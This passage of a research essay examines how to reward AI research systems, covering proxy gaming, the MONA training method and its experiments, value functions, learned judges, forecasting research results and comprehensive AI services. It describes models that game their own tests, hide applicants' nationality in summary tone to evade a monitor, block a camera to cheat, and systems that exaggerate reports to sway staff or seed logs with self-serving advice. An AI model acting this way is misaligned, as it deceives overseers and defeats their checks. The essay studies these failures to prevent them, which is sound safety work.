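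The danger grows with the number of proposals compared. If one proposal in 100 is dishonest, a set of four has about a 4% chance of including a dishonest one, and a set of 100 has a 63% chance. Reinforcement learning increases the danger because whenever a dishonest proposal wins, training makes similar proposals more common. A proxy that worked well when people used it to choose between a few ideas may therefore fail as a reward, as happened with some of the research agents that gamed their benchmark scores.

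Sigerson and colleagues describe the same failure on online platforms. A company might find that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and start sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 then rises, but it is no longer a sign that people like the service. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on advertisements, which predict sales but stop doing so when someone writes clickbait. They suggest also measuring time spent on the website. Adding measures makes cheating harder, but a system under strong training can still look for ways to cheat that none of the measures detect.

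### Which research suits a proxy

Proxies work best for research on training efficiency, because the laboratory wants a lower prediction error for the same computing power and can measure that at every model size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, models with equal error also had equal abilities, whichever of the two network designs they used. If a faster optimiser is no faster in the large model, the laboratory loses some computing power and finds out during the run. It should still expect the gain to shrink with model size, and test the most promising methods on a few larger models before giving the full reward.

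Data filters are a harder case because they change what a model learns as well as how fast it learns. Two filters can produce models with the same error on a general sample of text but different gaps in what they know, as September's users found.

Proxies work poorly for safety properties that appear only in deployment. A tiny model may be unable to deceive anyone, so testing it can't show whether a new training method makes a capable model more deceptive. The laboratory may also have no past cases of the failure from which to fit an index. Rare failures are also hard to catch in advance. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss the problem about 90% of the time. With a million conversations a day, the model would give such advice about 100 times.

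## Can a judge's foresight replace the outcome?

Early measurements cover only what somebody thought to measure, but a reviewer who reads the code of January's data filter might notice that it discards informal English and predict the complaints that arrive in September. The laboratory could use this foresight by asking reviewers in January how promising the filter looks and rewarding the research system according to their answer, without later adding June's score. Researchers call this kind of reward "approval".

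### Short-sighted training, far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed this idea at Google DeepMind into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. For example, a research system might leave a loophole in the evaluation code in January, which wouldn't raise its score until it used the loophole in May.

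In situation s, each training method favours the action a with the highest total:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: r(s, a) + E[γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …]
- MONA: r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, r₁ and r₂ are later rewards, and E is the average over what might happen next. MONA replaces the later rewards with a judge's estimate of how useful the action will be.

For the filter, the immediate reward could be the gain in January's small test. Suppose the strict filter gains 2 points in that test and reviewers add none, while the lenient filter gains 1 point and reviewers add 2 because it keeps more varied text. The lenient filter then scores higher, 3 points to 2, and the laboratory never uses June's score.

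In ordinary reinforcement learning, the points earned through the loophole in May also count towards the January session that created it, but under MONA they don't. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system under MONA has an incentive to influence its present situation, its immediate reward and the approval its action receives, but not any later situation or reward. It may still gain by misleading today's reviewers, but not by making next month's reviewers easier to mislead.

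The proof depends on the judge not observing what the action leads to. Reviewers can spend weeks on their assessment, as long as they don't wait to see how the successor turns out.

The size of a step also matters. If reviewers approve a whole day's session as one step, a system could alter the small test in the morning and benefit from the change in the afternoon. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the judge can evaluate it accurately and the system can't do unacceptable harm within it. For a capable research system, that may be much less than a day's work.

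### Three experiments

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. The researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The correctness score counted a tenth as much as the share of tests the program passed, so ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded correct but easy tests.

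Without MONA, the model had learned to cheat after about 500 training steps. When asked for a sorting program, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. It earned a high reward but did badly on tests it had not written. With MONA, the model earned less reward but did better on those separate tests. Each method had ten runs. MONA gave no extra reward for varied tests, but it gave none for writing tests that made the program easier to write.

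In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model using only the finances could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

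Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a higher score than that. The model had learned to describe similar finances in a favourable or doubtful tone depending on the applicant's nationality, and the program monitoring the summaries almost never detected it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

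The third experiment used a 16-square grid, where an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the results from the original team's published data. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of games. Training with MONA also stopped the cheating in an agent that had started out always cheating.

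The approval in this experiment came from an exact calculation of how well the intended strategy would do from each position. In effect, the judge already knew the right answer, unlike reviewers of a new data filter. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the approval, the agent had to look more steps ahead to do the task well, and looking further ahead made cheating more likely.

The MONA paper also describes a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce lasting collusion, but it didn't, so the experiment could not show whether MONA would prevent it.

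### What the system can no longer learn

MONA's drawback is that the system can't learn good strategies that its judges fail to appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but proved to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because a human judge would not have approved of it.

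Training on a judge's approval doesn't limit the system to copying the judge, because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have produced. In theory, if the approval for each action matches the results an expert would be expected to achieve from that point on, and training works perfectly, the system does at least as well as the expert. But in 2025 MONA's developers advised against using it on the systems of the time, because they thought the risks were still small enough to handle with monitoring and repairs.

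A research laboratory that rewards work based on a judge's forecast instead of the outcome would probably lose little on bug fixes and tidier data, which reviewers can assess. It could lose much more if a few surprising ideas produce most of its progress.

### Approving a plan and supervising its steps

In process supervision, a judge scores the individual steps of a system's work or reasoning, not just its final answer. This resembles MONA, but a step may also receive credit for later rewards. In the loan experiment, a monitor scored both models' summaries. MONA gave each summary only that score, while ordinary reinforcement learning also gave it credit for the decision that followed, and so rewarded summaries that looked neutral but secretly helped with that decision.

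| Method | What training discourages | What training can still reward |
|---|---|---|
| Process supervision, with later rewards added | Steps that look bad to the judge | Innocent-looking steps that set up a later gain |
| MONA | Steps whose only benefit is a later gain the judge does not foresee | A single action that misleads the judge |

Carlsmith describes a stricter form of process-based feedback, in which the judge never looks at results. Under MONA, the judge can look at immediate results, such as those of January's small test. This makes the feedback more informative but also lets the system cheat on that test.

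Supervising the reasoning can also miss information that a model conveys indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The model still hid nationality in its tone, probably because it was reluctant to mention it even before this training. So a monitor might catch a research system that writes about matching June's test questions, but the system's filter may be matched to those questions even if its reasoning never mentions them.

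### How a value function brings June back to January

Many reinforcement learning methods already use a kind of forecaster, called a value function. V(s) estimates the total reward still to come from situation s. After each step, the algorithm compares the estimate with what it has since learned:

V(s) ← V(s) + η · [r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next situation and η sets the size of the correction. Suppose the laboratory sets γ to 1 and η to ½, and every successor that uses a certain filter scores 4 points in June. The values start at zero, and the algorithm goes through the steps in order each time.

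| Successors so far | Value in January, after adopting the filter | Value in March, during the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 |

The first June score raises only the March value. The January value starts to rise with the second successor, and eventually both approach 4. The laboratory can then reward a similar filter in January for the expected 4 points, without waiting for June.

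Potential-based shaping uses such forecasts to speed up learning. It gives each step an extra reward equal to the change in a forecast, Φ:

extra reward = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ at 1, these extra rewards add up to the last forecast minus the first. If the designers set the last forecast to zero, the total is always −Φ(start), whatever the system did in between. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best even if the forecasts are wrong. The same holds for other values of γ. But this also means shaping preserves any reward hack that was the best policy without it.

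Suppose the laboratory forecasts 2 points before it sees any proposal. A research system can then propose the strict filter, the lenient filter, or a leaky one that lets through text resembling the June test questions. The leaky filter would score 5 points in June, but reviewers who read the proposal in January expect it to add nothing.

| Filter | June's score | Reviewers' forecast | Reward from reviewers alone | Total if June's score is added | Reward from a value function trained on June's scores |
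|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Lenient | 3 | 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Leaky | 5 | 0 | −2 | +3 | +3 |

The lenient filter wins if the reward is the reviewers' forecast alone. If the laboratory later adds the difference between June's score and the forecast, the leaky filter wins, so asking reviewers first hasn't prevented the cheating. The leaky filter also wins if the laboratory gives rewards only in January but calculates them with an accurate value function trained on earlier June scores.

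Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this last result. If the approval equals the value function of an optimal policy for the original task, MONA also learns an optimal policy for that task. They present this as a performance benefit, but when the original reward has a loophole, an optimal policy may exploit it. Their grid experiment avoided this by basing approval on the intended strategy rather than the one with the highest reward.

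### When the forecaster is too good

A good enough forecaster can therefore restore the incentive that the laboratory wanted to remove. In a footnote to *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines a person who sees a model act, predicts how many gold coins the action will eventually earn, and immediately rewards the model for that number. If the predictions are perfect, the updates can be identical to those the model would have received after the coins arrived.

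Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode leaves out forecasts, but he admits that one could plausibly extend it to the arrival of the coins. He warns that predictions can train a model to plan far ahead even when the incentivized episode is short. A laboratory therefore can't dismiss the incentive to raise June's score just because it makes all its updates in January.

A forecast could even provide a stronger incentive than the real result. Because of chance variation, a single June score often favours the worse of two similar filters, whereas a perfect forecast of the average score would always favour the better one.

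Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The right-hand column applies each one to the filter.

| Source of approval | What the laboratory would ask or do |
|---|---|
| The judge's own plan | Ask reviewers whether the filter would help them build the successor themselves |
| The judge's estimate of usefulness | Ask reviewers how useful the filter is, assuming the research system carries on with the project |
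| A stronger predictor | Ask a prediction market or a separate research team |
| A simulation with the judge in control | Let reviewers finish the project in an accurate simulator, and reward the result |
| A simulation with the AI in control | Let the research system finish it in the simulator, and reward the result |
| The real outcome | Wait for June, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

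They expect the second option to be the right choice in many cases, but warn that stronger predictors may not reveal the reasons for their predictions. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly bet on a high reward, without telling anyone that the reward came from cheating. The overseer would then approve the summary without understanding why it worked.

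An experiment confirmed that using simulated results as approval can bring back cheating. The team had a frozen copy of a model make the loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The model in training soon learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, even though the model in training received no reward for its own later decisions.

The laboratory should ask reviewers whether they understand why the filter would make the successor better for users, rather than how high June's score will be, because an accurate forecast of the score would favour the leaky filter. This protects the laboratory only if reviewers can't secretly substitute a powerful model's forecast for their own judgment.

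Approval could also teach the system to care about the long-term results its judges predict, or just about the judges' opinions. Carlsmith points out that how far ahead the system learns to look then depends on how far ahead the judges look, and is no longer limited by the episode. He also suspects that judgments distinguish between similar goals less well than real results would. For instance, a judge might see that a plan will make a company successful in three years, but miss the harm it does to others.

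### When the judge is itself a trained model

Training needs far more judgments than people can provide, so a laboratory would probably train a model to judge. Heath tried this in the grid experiment. Two simple classifiers learned from examples to estimate the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the probability that it belonged to cheating. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

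In the best run with learned approval, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, and that longer training might bring back either competence or cheating. We therefore can't tell from this result whether learned approval is safe.

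A judge can also learn directly from late outcomes. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model to predict, from titles and abstracts, which of two papers had received relatively more citations. It then used this judge to reward another model for proposing research ideas. The judge could score ideas without waiting years for citations, but its rewards still reflected past citation patterns, including any tendency for fashionable topics to be cited more. A judge trained on how past filters affected June's scores could likewise keep giving leaky filters an advantage.

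### How well can models predict research results?

The simplest test is to predict which of two ideas will work better. The system in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 pairs, and for 63.6% in a further test of whether the skill generalises. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) drew 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 20.13% to 77.1%. Guessing would give 50%, so the untrained model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The two results of about 77% are close to the 80% that small training runs achieved in *DataDecide*, although the questions were different.

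Predicting the size of an effect is harder. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models the task, the current program, a proposed idea and the code change, and asked for the new score. The dataset contained 288 ideas on eight tasks. The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the ideas it was tested on, with an R² of 0.49 out of a possible 1. The worst, Kimi K3, got 69% right, with an R² of 0.13.

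Under a simple bell-curve model, the idea that a judge ranks first achieves on average √R² of the best idea's gain, with both measured from the average idea. Claude Opus 5.5 has an R² of 0.49, so its top-ranked idea would achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain. This might justify using Claude to decide which ideas to test. But the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so it may have been easier to predict whether an idea would raise or lower the score than it would be if all the ideas were meant to help.

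All five models underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, the best model typically predicted about 1.2. Scaling up the predictions could correct for this, but not for the large differences in accuracy between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

On average, a model rated its own ideas 0.01 standard deviations higher than the other models did, a difference indistinguishable from zero. That is encouraging for a laboratory that uses the same model as its research system and its judge. But none of the models had learned to influence the judge through its proposals, so the result provides little evidence about what a model would learn from being rewarded for approval.

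Records of past experiments help a judge rank new ideas. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records from nine research settings. Knowledge from experiments in a setting raised the rank correlation for new ideas there by 0.27. In one case, experience from three other settings reduced the loss from choosing the wrong experiments by 78%.

Some apparent foresight comes from knowing the task rather than understanding the idea. *MLE-World* (2026) trained a model to predict what happens when a machine-learning program runs. It found that typical results for the task already predict many scores, though they don't explain why a particular program fails. A judge should therefore have to beat simple guesses. *TasteVal* (2026) uses two such guesses in its prediction test: the last score in the run and the best score so far.

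Judges can also combine a plan with early measurements. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed language models the first 20% of a training run, along with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. In one set of runs, a code change took effect only after the first 20%. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ordered all 36 pairs of runs correctly, while picking the run that was ahead so far was right 46% of the time. But across the whole study, no method reliably identified runs that would later fail, so a laboratory that relied on such a judge to catch harmful research could miss the most important cases.

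### Scoring an edit before anyone runs it

Even a weak forecast can help a search. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) scored proposed changes to a coding agent's software before running them. Their formula used the existing agent's success rate and eight numbers calculated from the text of the change. The predictions had rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.34 with the measured results in four combinations of model and benchmark.

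The search still produced slightly better agents. With GPT-4o on one set of programming problems, the final agent solved 87.0%, compared with 84.2% when the search used only the existing agent's success rate. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's method, which ranks agents by their descendants, reached 85.1% with the same number of evaluations. The gap between 85.1% and 87.0% is small enough to be chance.

Making the forecasts took few resources once the formula was fitted, but fitting it required testing 96 changes, which used about two-thirds of the evaluation budget on one benchmark and a larger share on the other. A laboratory can run that many tests when each is a set of short programming problems, but not when each requires building a successor model.

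### Judges who see the finished work

A judge can also use a rubric, a list of specific things to check. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a language model scored research plans without running them, and the score was the fraction of rubric items that a plan satisfied. The planning model couldn't see the rubric, which made it harder to write a plan that merely repeated the right phrases. For the filter, the rubric might include an item on whether informal English survives, but someone would have to think of it.

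*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to judge completed work. The agent, Faraday, has 27 billion weights and directs a larger coding model. It gets an hour to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper without seeing the original. A judge then has ten minutes to inspect the code and the record of the session, and may rerun parts of the work. The judge compares the result with the original figure and scores five things, including scientific integrity and whether the experiment tests what the paper describes.

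The judge also gives each turn of the session a weight for how much credit it deserves, so a pointless directory listing doesn't have to get an equal share of the reward. During training, the researchers used three judgments of each session to reduce noise. They mention that another team had reported negative results with a different version of these weights.

According to the judge, Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine-learning tasks and on 60% of tasks from papers applying AI to other sciences, a field left out of training. Researchers who compared some of the sessions also preferred Faraday's work where the judge had favored it.

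The judge sees what the agent achieved, and the reward covers the whole hour, so this isn't approval in MONA's sense. An agent could therefore gain by preparing a misleading result early in the session. But the reward arrives long before any successor exists, so it gives the agent no incentive to tamper with an evaluation months later. The harder problem is that there is no original figure to compare a new data filter with.

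### Persuasive reports and unpromising ideas

Judges who rely on what a research system writes may reward it for sounding successful. In individual sessions, Falck and colleagues found Faraday less likely than the frontier models it competed with to hard-code outputs or take shortcuts that made its results look better. A judge who read only the final report might miss such shortcuts.

A judge who believed an exaggerated report would reinforce the exaggeration along with the research. MONA doesn't prevent this, because writing a misleading report can be a single step. To catch this, the judge would have to read the code and repeat some of the experiments, as Faraday's judge can. The judge can check the January test that way, but a claim about how the filter will affect a much larger model remains a forecast.

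Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject an unusual filter that would have worked. This is harder to notice because nobody trains a successor with the filter, so there is no June score to compare with their judgment. Training then makes the research system less likely to propose anything similar. The laboratory could estimate how often this happens by testing a random sample of rejected proposals on small models, although this would miss ideas that work only at a large scale.

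## What if late outcomes inform people and records but never the reward?

A laboratory can learn from June's score without using it as a reward. It can train the research system on other tasks, such as reproducing published results, or reward each session on the day it ends. The late outcomes then go to people, to written records the system can read, or to a search procedure built around a model with fixed weights.

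Under this arrangement, the research system proposes the data filter in January and reports on its small test. Staff decide in March whether to use the filter. In June they add the successor's scores to a research log, and in September someone traces the complaints about informal English to the filter and logs the cause. When the system starts another filter in October, it reads the log and keeps informal English. Nobody has updated its weights for any of these results.

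A reward changes the weights of the policy π(a | s), while a log entry changes the situation s, so deleting the entry would restore the system's earlier behaviour. An entry can also be more precise than a reward. A penalty of −5 makes everything the system did in January less likely, including the sensible parts, whereas a sentence about informal English identifies the mistake. Staff still have to assign the credit, but once they suspect the filter, they can run it on informal text and see what it discards. That is far easier than measuring how much it contributed to June's score.

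A search procedure like the one Si and colleagues ran can use late results to choose which earlier filters to vary next. But each round needs a new successor model, so at three successors a year, even ten rounds would take more than three years.

### Can services do the research while people decide?

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues for a similar division of labour. AI development consists of many separate tasks, such as suggesting designs, testing them and assessing user feedback. Drexler proposes automating each one as a *service* that does a bounded task with limited time and resources. Better services help build still better ones, so AI could improve quickly without any single system that improves itself or makes long-term plans. One service would create new services, so Drexler sees little practical reason to build an all-purpose agent.

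People would still guide the research by setting objectives and assessing results, and monitor it so that they could step in if something looked dangerous. Neither role need slow the research down. For the filter, small tests might run without individual approval, and staff would decide in March whether to adopt the result.

This creates a risk that the system will manipulate the staff. If training rewards the system for the expected improvement in the successor, the reward for a proposal is:

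P(adopted) · V

Suppose the filter brings an improvement of 3 points if the laboratory adopts it, and staff adopt it 40% of the time after a plain report and 90% of the time after an exaggerated one. The plain report then gets an average reward of 1.2, and the exaggerated one 2.7. Drexler proposes optimising advice only for its results *if people follow it*. Both reports would then get a reward of 3, so exaggerating would bring no benefit.

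For this remedy to work, the laboratory would have to test some rejected filters too, or correct for the chance of adoption. If it measures V only for filters it adopts, exaggerated reports on good filters still produce more updates, because they make staff more likely to adopt those filters. The laboratory would also have to use an early estimate of V instead of June's real score, because with the real score the system still gains by letting test questions into the training text.

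Drexler also expects optimisation to keep services focused, leaving them "no spare time to daydream about world domination". That seems right for elaborate plans that waste computing power. The argument is less convincing for a weak preference that only decides between two equally good filters, because such a preference uses almost no computing power.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubts that bounded services can compete with more unified systems. Many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing the comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it constantly, and it is unclear how separate services would share that work. An overseer would also have to combine the services. If it carries out complex plans, it might need arbitrarily long episodes, which would bring back the long time horizon the services were supposed to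 avoid. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, in which case their disagreement is about how well such a system would perform.

Ngo also expects companies to remove people from the process for efficiency. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice adds nothing by approving it. Anthropic's figures fit both views so far, since Claude led a fast-growing share of the measured research but ran none of it entirely on its own. If staff approve whatever filter the system recommends, they are no longer an independent check on it.

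### How the outcome can still reach the weights

Drexler's scheme would not by itself keep late outcomes out of training, because people's guidance can help train the research components, developers keep the learning algorithms they approve of, and experience with deployed systems informs upgrades. A laboratory that wanted to keep June's score out of the weights would have to find and close routes like these.

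One way a late outcome can still reach a later model is through its training text. Suppose the laboratory publishes a report in July that credits lenient filters with part of the successor's improvement. The next model trains on the report, learns that lenient filters worked, and may propose them when it does research. Unlike a reward, this teaches the model about a result without reinforcing everything the January system did to get it. But training on text can change more than what a model knows. In the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, versions of o3 behaved differently after training on invented documents about what their grader rewards.

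The laboratory can easily keep its internal log out of the training text by labelling the files. It can't do the same for public results, since news stories and other researchers will repeat them in different words. Withholding the results would deprive other researchers of them, and filtering out everything on the subject would leave the next model knowing less about its own field. The laboratory might reasonably allow published facts into the training text, since it would want the research system to know them anyway.

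Late outcomes can also influence later systems through developers' choice of training recipe. If a research system produced good successors, its developers will probably train the next one in much the same way, with the same tasks and short-term rewards. This selection is usually weak, as when a laboratory chooses between model lines. To prevent it completely, developers would have to choose recipes using only short tests and safety checks, without considering whether earlier systems did useful research. They might then keep a recipe whose systems do well on the tests but produce bad successors, which a company is very unlikely to accept.

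Late outcomes affect training most strongly through logs of successful projects. Suppose the laboratory has logs of 100 filter projects, half strict and half lenient. In October a team selects the projects whose code is still in use as examples of good work, which leaves 10 strict filters and 40 lenient ones. A model trained to imitate them will propose lenient filters 80% of the time instead of 50%. Nobody on the team looked at June's scores, but those scores determined which code stayed in use. Training on the laboratory's current code would have a similar effect, since that code contains only the changes that people kept.

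The laboratory can prevent this by choosing its training examples on the day each session ends and never changing them. For code, it can train on copies saved at the time, including code that later failed, or let the system read the current code while it works instead of training on it. But the laboratory would then keep training models to imitate January's filter after learning in September that it was harmful. It could make an exception for harmful examples, but every exception lets a late outcome affect the weights.

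### When notes influence later sessions

As the laboratory closes more routes, it depends more on its records, which could also pass on unwanted goals. Suppose the research system writes in the log during one session that successors do better when their training text includes more of its own output. In later sessions it copies the advice into its plans, and each successor picks up more of its habits. A safety test before deployment might miss this because the log would still be empty.

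Late outcomes can also determine which notes survive. If staff delete notes that preceded bad successors and keep the rest, they are running an outer loop on the text of the log, even though no weights change. This selection would be slow with only three successors a year. A note that makes each day's work look better would probably spread faster than one whose benefits take a year to appear.

Changes to text are easier to inspect and undo than changes to weights. The laboratory can let only staff record outcomes, and have a fresh copy of the model, with no access to earlier notes, look for suspicious entries. It can also restart some sessions with an empty log and compare their behaviour with that of sessions that keep theirs. These precautions take staff time and lose some useful notes. They would work less well if systems stored their memories as numbers that people can't read.

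### What contracts for human researchers suggest

Economists have studied how delayed rewards affect people's willingness to try new methods. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) turns the bandit problem into a contract between an employer and a worker who does two projects in a row. On each project the worker can use the usual method, try a new one, or shirk. The employer sees only whether each project succeeds.

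Suppose the usual method succeeds 50% of the time. The new one has a 40% chance at first, but if it succeeds once, its chance of succeeding again is 90%. A worker who tries the new method and returns to the usual one after a failure can expect this many successes:

0.4 + 0.4 · 0.9 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 1.06

The usual method gives 1.00, so the new one is worth trying. Which results the employer should pay for depends on how likely each one is under the two plans.

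| Result | Usual method both times | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| First project succeeds | 50% | 40% |
| First project fails | 50% | 60% |
| Both projects succeed | 25% | 36% |

A bonus for success on the first project encourages people to use the usual method, but they are more likely to try the new one if the bonus requires succeeding twice. Manso proves that the best contract for exploration pays for success on the second project, including after an early failure, and pays nothing for an early success alone. Someone who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than someone who does the reverse.

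Sometimes the best contract even pays for early failure. Suppose the usual method works 80% of the time, and a new method has a 70% chance of always working and a 30% chance of never working. A first failure is 1.5 times as likely with the new method, while two successes are only 1.09 times as likely, so failure is better evidence that the worker tried something new. The employer still has to reward late success, or the worker could earn the payment for early failure by shirking.

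Separate short-term contracts can't reproduce this. If shirking succeeds 20% of the time in the first example and both methods take equal effort, Manso's formulas imply that no series of short contracts will get the worker to try the new method, because a payment for early success large enough to prevent shirking also makes the usual method more attractive. A reward for January's small test resembles a short contract, because it is final before anyone knows how the filter performs in June.

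### Evidence from long-term funding

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for this effect among life scientists. They studied scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American organisation that tolerates early failure, reviews scientists over long periods and lets them change direction. The comparison group was similarly accomplished scientists with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which had shorter review cycles and predefined deliverables. The study weighted the groups to make their earlier careers similar, then compared how each group's output changed.

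The institute's funding raised the number of papers its scientists published by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' age. If the institute had just picked people who were about to do well, we would expect more successes but not more failures. The increase in both suggests that the scientists took more risks.

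The institute did not choose scientists at random, and its funding differed in several ways. It tolerated failure, but it also considered long-term results when deciding whether to renew an appointment, so the study can't show whether tolerance would have been enough without the late reward. Manso cites a laboratory experiment he ran with Florian Ederer. Participants who were rewarded for late success and not penalized for early failure explored more than those on a fixed wage, who weren't penalized for failure either. This suggests that the late reward matters, at least for people.

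### What carries over to AI systems

The arithmetic about early success still applies when late outcomes don't affect the reward. If unfamiliar filters usually do worse in January's test, rewarding that test makes the research system less likely to propose them, whatever its goals. A laboratory that excludes late outcomes should therefore avoid penalising every early failure. It could reward a well-designed experiment even when the filter doesn't work, or train the system on other tasks.

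An AI system may not need an incentive to explore. In Manso's model, workers have to be paid to explore because work takes effort. If neither the familiar method nor the new one took effort, they would have no conflict with the employer and need no incentive. An AI system has no obvious equivalent of tiredness, so a laboratory might just instruct it to try unusual filters and accept the failures. But a system rewarded in training for thousands of safe proposals may keep making them out of habit, even when told to be bold.

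A grant also works differently from a reward in training. Scientists know the grant's terms and can choose riskier projects while it lasts, then choose differently under the next one. A training reward arrives after the work and changes the weights, even if the system never knew about it. Whatever it reinforces can affect every later session, including those where nobody wants the system to consider results months away. The laboratory can't withdraw that influence the way a funder can withdraw a grant, so the gains from long-term funding don't show that late rewards would be worth the risk.

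The 96% also does not measure how much a laboratory would lose by leaving late outcomes out of the reward. A research system can still read about June's results and act on them, and people can still choose ambitious projects for it. The loss is probably greatest for judgment that nobody can put into words. Staff can write down that a filter should keep informal English, but they may be unable to explain how to tell which of a hundred odd ideas deserves a large training run.
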